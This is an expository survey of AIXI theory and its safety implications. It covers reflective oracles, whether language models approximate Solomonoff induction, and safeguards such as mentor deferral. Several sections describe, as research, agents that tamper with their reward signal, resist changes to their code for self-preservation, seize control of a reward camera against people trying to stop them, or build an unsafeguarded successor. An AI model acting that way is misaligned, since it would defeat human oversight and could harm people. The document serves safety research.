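Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They consider a simplified case where the only alternative to the original agent is a simpleton that cannot use the box properly. In this case, they argue, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because once its reward is at the maximum, it can lose reward only if its code is changed. They present most of their results as informal arguments, not theorems.

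This behaviour comes from making a signal the goal, not from Cartesian separation. A world with a delusion box can be an ordinary computable environment, which AIXI can model correctly. An agent that understood its own hardware would be better at taking over the signal.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the concern from AIXI to advanced agents in general. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The training data fit two hypotheses equally well, one that the reward is the number on the box and the other that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will be 1, which supports the second hypothesis and gives the agent a reason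 to take control of the camera.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and it must rationally weigh the benefits and drawbacks of testing them. It must not start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended, and the test must have only minor drawbacks. It must have a wide enough range of actions to make some form of interference possible, and it must be likely to beat less capable opponents, including the people who try to stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the feared outcome as competition for resources such as energy, which would leave people too little to grow food.

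The assumption about bias is the easiest to dispute, because designers might find a way to train such a bias into a system. Whether trained systems pursue reward at all is a separate question. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk, but have concerns about all of them.

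### Putting the agent back into its world

AIXI has no hypothesis that contains another AIXI, and better training data cannot give it one. If two agents predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Bayesian learning about other agents works best when each agent gives some prior probability to what the others really do, a condition called a grain of truth. AIXI fails this condition when it faces another AIXI, because the other's behaviour is incomputable.

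In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution, the reflective oracle. This hypothetical device answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program consults the same device. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, since the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But the oracle may randomize when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and there is no contradiction. Players of rock-paper-scissors avoid being predictable in the same way, by choosing each move a third of the time.

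In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They replaced AIXI's hypotheses with all the environments that a program can compute with the oracle's help. Such a program can also compute an agent that plans optimally over this larger class, so the class includes worlds containing other agents like it. The agent may still explore too little to behave well. They also showed that agents using Thompson sampling eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing strategy alone. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

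Wyeth and Hutter consider this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It is limit-computable with a suitable oracle, whereas researchers have shown this for the original AIXI only by allowing a margin of error. But there are many reflective oracles, and nobody has found a reason to treat one as standard.

A more direct repair is to predict actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that echoes the agent's action, returning 1 for 1 and 0 for 0, and proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. But no program can generate such a sequence, and an adversary has to choose it. Joint AIXI might never produce one itself, so the proof does not show that it would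 fail in practice.

The failure also depends on letting the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, the shortfall that Martin and his coauthors interpreted as death. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn to predict any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. It is an open problem whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

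*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an intermediate approach. Its agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and has separate beliefs about each. It predicts how it will behave later and chooses the best next action given that prediction, rather than searching through all future plans.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google combined these ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agents considers whole universes that include itself and any other agents. Reflective oracles provide the grain of truth. Because an agent's beliefs about itself and about others are connected, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

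This changes how the agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $p$ expects to get $3p$ from cooperating and $5-4p$ from defecting. It cooperates when $p$ is above about 0.71, so it cooperates with an exact copy, for which $p$ is 1. Under standard game theory, a player should defect even against a copy, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is rational.

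Meulemans and his coauthors show that a preference for simplicity encourages agents to expect such similarities, because a universe with two agents that share code has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They also prove that their agents come to act almost optimally given what the agents believe, but those beliefs can be wrong about actions that no agent tries, as with the lever that AIXI never pulls.

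All these repaired agents still have unlimited computation. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent built on a reflective oracle knows every consequence of its beliefs, which no real embedded agent could. Such an agent would gain nothing from a faster processor, so the theory is little guide to systems that would benefit from one. Wyeth and Hutter call it a serious limitation that nobody knows how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better one. A real system would have to judge whether to trust a more capable successor without being able to work out everything it would think.

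## Whether AIXI describes real AI systems

AIXI weighs every program and plans through every possible future, so a working agent has to approximate both steps with less computation. Joel Veness and colleagues built one, MC-AIXI, in 2011. It replaces the programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and uses a mathematical shortcut to average over an enormous number of trees at once. To plan, it samples possible futures at random and favours the actions that did well in them. Without being given the rules, it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

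MC-AIXI cannot learn a pattern that depends on more of the past than its trees cover, and today's leading systems were not developed from it. The bolder claim is that AIXI's theory describes large language models, which nobody designed with AIXI in mind. These models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word or word fragment in a text.

### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor. If the predictor gave a symbol probability $p$, the compressed file needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for it. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes only 0.15 bits. Training a language model reduces the total number of bits needed for the training text, so learning to predict the text is the same task as learning to compress it. Solomonoff induction also favours short descriptions, and a compressed file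 together with its decompressor is a program that prints the text.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to prove this resemblance. They construct programs that each combine a trained network, a compressed text, the number of steps needed to decompress it and a random seed that determines how the text continues. The weights of these programs add up to a prior that never exceeds Solomonoff's, because it counts only some of the programs that his does. This prior rises towards Solomonoff's as the network compresses better. For long texts, its predictions match the network's.

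The proof establishes less than its conclusion suggests. The match between the prior and the network would also hold for an untrained network, and the argument doesn't limit how far the prior can fall below Solomonoff's. Wan and Mei also build the network's weights into the reference machine, so many gigabytes of numbers don't count toward the length of a program. Their experiments tested one practical consequence, that a model should learn more from examples in its prompt that are hard for it. Choosing such examples improved the classification of spam, emotions and news, especially for smaller models, but someone might have recommended hard examples without using Solomonoff's theory.

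### Networks trained on random programs

A more direct test is to train a network on the kind of data that Solomonoff induction assumes. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Using only the outputs, they trained networks to predict the next symbol for 500,000 rounds, with 128 sequences in each. With unlimited capacity, perfect training and no limits on the programs, such a network would reproduce Solomonoff's predictions.

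Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from the hidden programs. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random context trees, for which the best possible predictor is the averaging method that MC-AIXI uses. The largest transformer, a network of the type behind most language models, matched that predictor but did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those it was trained on.

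Training on random programs made transformers only slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the programs to the learner. One network writes programs and a second predicts their output. The first earns a reward for programs that build on what the second has recently been learning. Neither trains on natural data, although the researchers used some text and DNA to choose the training settings. The second network's predictions of text, images, speech and music still improved steadily as the researchers used more computation. It also learned to reverse strings and add numbers from examples in its input.

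This is good evidence that very different kinds of data share patterns which a network can learn from programs alone, but weaker evidence for the universal prior as a guide to real learning. Networks trained on programs from a fixed prior that favours short programs improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples. The researchers found arithmetic sequences among 164 million programs drawn from that prior, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The self-play system had produced all four of the missing kinds by round 512.

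AIXI has unlimited computation, so it loses nothing by considering useless programs, but a small network that trains on them has less time to train on useful ones. All the networks in this experiment had fewer than 25 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody knows whether the results hold for networks thousands of times larger.

### What the approximation leaves unexplained

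Genewein and colleagues treat training a huge predictor on internet text as an approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. AIXI's design would then add planning, although work such as Self-AIXI suggests that the predictor could do most of the planning too. Genewein and colleagues describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models are still weak at continuing to learn after training, handling very long tasks and planning robustly.

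Ebtekar and colleagues also think that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they identify a gap in the evidence. Even perfect samples from Solomonoff's prior do not determine what a network will do with inputs it has never seen. The synthetic data therefore cannot fully explain why these networks generalize, and some of the preference for simplicity must come from the networks and the way they learn.

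They cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that points to one source of this preference for simplicity. Among all possible parameter settings of a wide network, a disproportionate share compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A setting picked at random from those that fit the data is therefore likely to compute a fairly simple function. It is still unknown whether this preference extends to short programs in general and how it affects practical training.

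*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects program length to the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures roughly how many of a model's parameters matter. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. The paper proves that Solomonoff induction can compress $n$ data points using at most about $\lambda \log n$ bits, plus a constant, more than the model's best parameter setting would need. Program length and $\lambda$ are therefore compatible measures of simplicity. But the result is only an upper bound, and it does not show that a trained network comes close to Solomonoff induction.

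### How small errors grow

Suppose that a network does come close. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee it keeps. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true environment, and let $\eta$ be the number of extra bits the network needs in total, averaged over all environments, compared with the ideal predictor. The network's total squared error $S$ then satisfies

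$$S \le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The first term comes from the ideal predictor, and the second comes from approximating it. For an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, $w$ is about one in a million. If $\eta$ is 0.001, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,000. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur in infinitely many environments. A network can guess at random after an opening that is rare overall but certain in one environment, and predict well everywhere else.

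The extra error, averaged over all environments, is only about as large as $\eta$. A system can therefore score well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly in unusual situations. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for important but rare tasks.

The problem is worse for an agent because it chooses which situations it will meet. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026), an agent that plans with an approximate predictor can favor actions whose results the predictor overestimates. If the environment is rare and the training data seldom include those actions, the two kinds of rarity can multiply. Approximating Solomonoff induction well is therefore not enough to approximate AIXI well.

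### The argument for specialization

Some machine-learning researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject universality as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that even humans are specialists who fail to notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly by computer standards. The paper proposes aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in human ability.

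They classify Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as "Not Feasible", because no system with finite resources can perform well in every computable environment. An agent that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

Like Goertzel's objection about resources, the energy argument is weak against AIXI as an upper bound but stronger against AIXI as a description of real systems, which have to economize. It also assumes an even division, whereas the Legg-Hutter score strongly favours simple environments.

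The history of machine learning only partly supports specialization. Ebtekar and colleagues note that neural networks with a few built-in assumptions about images overtook methods based on hand-designed features, and that networks with even fewer assumptions have since largely replaced those networks. Designers got better results by building in less knowledge and letting the systems learn useful biases from data. This is compatible with Goldfeder's emphasis on fast adaptation, but it gives little reason to expect narrow systems to outperform more general ones.

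### Reward as a goal or as a signal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training with reward does not usually produce a system that, like AIXI, chooses actions to get the most reward. Reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations came before it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the habits of recognizing rubbish and picking it up, but the robot may never form the goal of getting reward.

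Cohen and colleagues argued that advanced agents would take over their reward signal, but they assumed that the agent has no strong bias towards the goal its designers intended. Turner describes how training might create such a bias. His argument does not rule out reward-seeking, because a system that understands its training could discover that aiming at reward works well, and training would then strengthen that habit too. It also applies less well to systems, such as MC-AIXI, that explicitly search for high-reward plans.

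Another objection, from a critic of AIXI-based safety research, is that AIXI solves the wrong problem because nothing in its equation requires reward to convey what people want. The critic argues that developers use reward to communicate the behaviour they want, and keep a training method only if it does so reasonably well. Current models first learn from human text and then receive rewards for separate, limited tasks through a fairly secure channel.

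The critic accepts that developers may move to longer tasks and continual learning, but expects them to do so only if reward still works as a signal. Someone could change the critic's mind by building a series of agents, each better than the last at learning what people want, and showing that the final one ignores the signal as AIXI would. Researchers could also test trained systems in situations where pursuing the reward doesn't produce the intended result, and check whether stronger systems choose the reward more often.

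### Whether intelligence has a simple core

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo named the assumption behind much of this work "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which has an exact definition that physicists can build on (mass times velocity), with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is also a useful concept, but nobody can write down the fitness function of a real tiger, because it depends on countless details of the tiger's surroundings. Ngo doubted that intelligence is like momentum. If he is right, a one-line equation for the ideal agent may leave out most of what makes real agents intelligent.

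Abram Demski of MIRI replied that his view was closer to the comparison with fitness, and that his research did not depend on the difference. Biologists consider fitness important without first settling how exact the concept is. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the difference mattered because engineers can build many layers of design on an exact theory, but with a rough one, the errors accumulate after a layer or two. Demski's reply is enough to justify studying AIXI, but a safety guarantee for a real machine needs the kind of precision Shah described.

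Whether AIXI describes real AI systems may depend on whether the question is about prediction or action. Mathematically, changing the reference machine does only limited harm to the predictions of Solomonoff induction but can reverse AIXI's behaviour. Experiments with random programs have also produced mixed results.

Better evidence would come from measuring whether networks of different designs become more alike, and closer to Solomonoff induction, as they grow. The best evidence would come if researchers used a theorem about AIXI to predict behaviour that nobody expected from trained agents, and experiments then confirmed the prediction. So far the theory has mainly explained behaviour engineers had already seen, such as language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

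### AIXI in safety research

AIXI Labs, a safety organization that began work in 2026, aims to produce that sort of evidence. Its researchers, including Aram Ebtekar and Cole Wyeth, study dangers and safeguards in variants of AIXI and plan to test the most promising ones on agents built from language models. They expect agents that keep learning and pursue long-term goals to become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but acknowledge that this claim needs a more rigorous argument.

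Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Standard theories of learning from reward often assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes the danger by assumption. AIXI can fall into traps, and it can come to value its reward signal over what people wanted. Wyeth's position does not require language models to resemble AIXI closely, but a safeguard that works for AIXI would still need separate testing on them.

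*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) shows what this research can offer. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible, where the designer chooses a large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new, because its experience cannot rule out that some new event, once it occurs, would bring a reward of $-L$ forever. Ebtekar and Cohen use this fear as a safeguard, although a similar fear traps AIXI in a bad policy under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

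If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, the value it expects from its own best plan is at most

$$1\cdot(1-p) - L\cdot p = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

Whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, the agent gives control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI system. If $L$ is 999, a 0.2% probability of disaster is enough to trigger this. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times to learn from the mentor's actions. The chance that such a period begins is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step one million.

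Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results:

- **Capability.** The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first $T$ steps grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.
- **Safety.** Take any event that a program of $K$ bits can recognize. If $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the agent's own planning never causes the event before a mentor does.

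The safety result has the advantage of not requiring anyone to list the dangerous events in advance. But each extra bit in an event's description doubles the $L$ that the guarantee requires. Ignoring the constant, an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ of about $10^{30}$. A larger $L$ also makes the agent more cautious about everything.

The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so the safeguard would also block beneficial achievements that its mentors could not manage. The safeguard also depends on the mentors never causing a catastrophe. The agent might also build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

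Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that developers can adapt the method to neural networks if the networks approximate Solomonoff induction well enough. But the safeguard depends on good judgement about events that have never happened, and Li and Teng's result does not rule out that an approximation will make its largest errors in such rare cases.

Suwandi examines this problem for agents with a limited lifetime. If designers know how far the approximate values can be from the ideal ones, they can make the agent defer earlier by that margin, so that it always defers when the ideal agent would. But the guarantee on the agent's predictions is weaker when its history is less probable. Suwandi also constructs a case in which the approximate agent defers exactly when the ideal agent does, but lacks the ideal agent's protection against a particular event.
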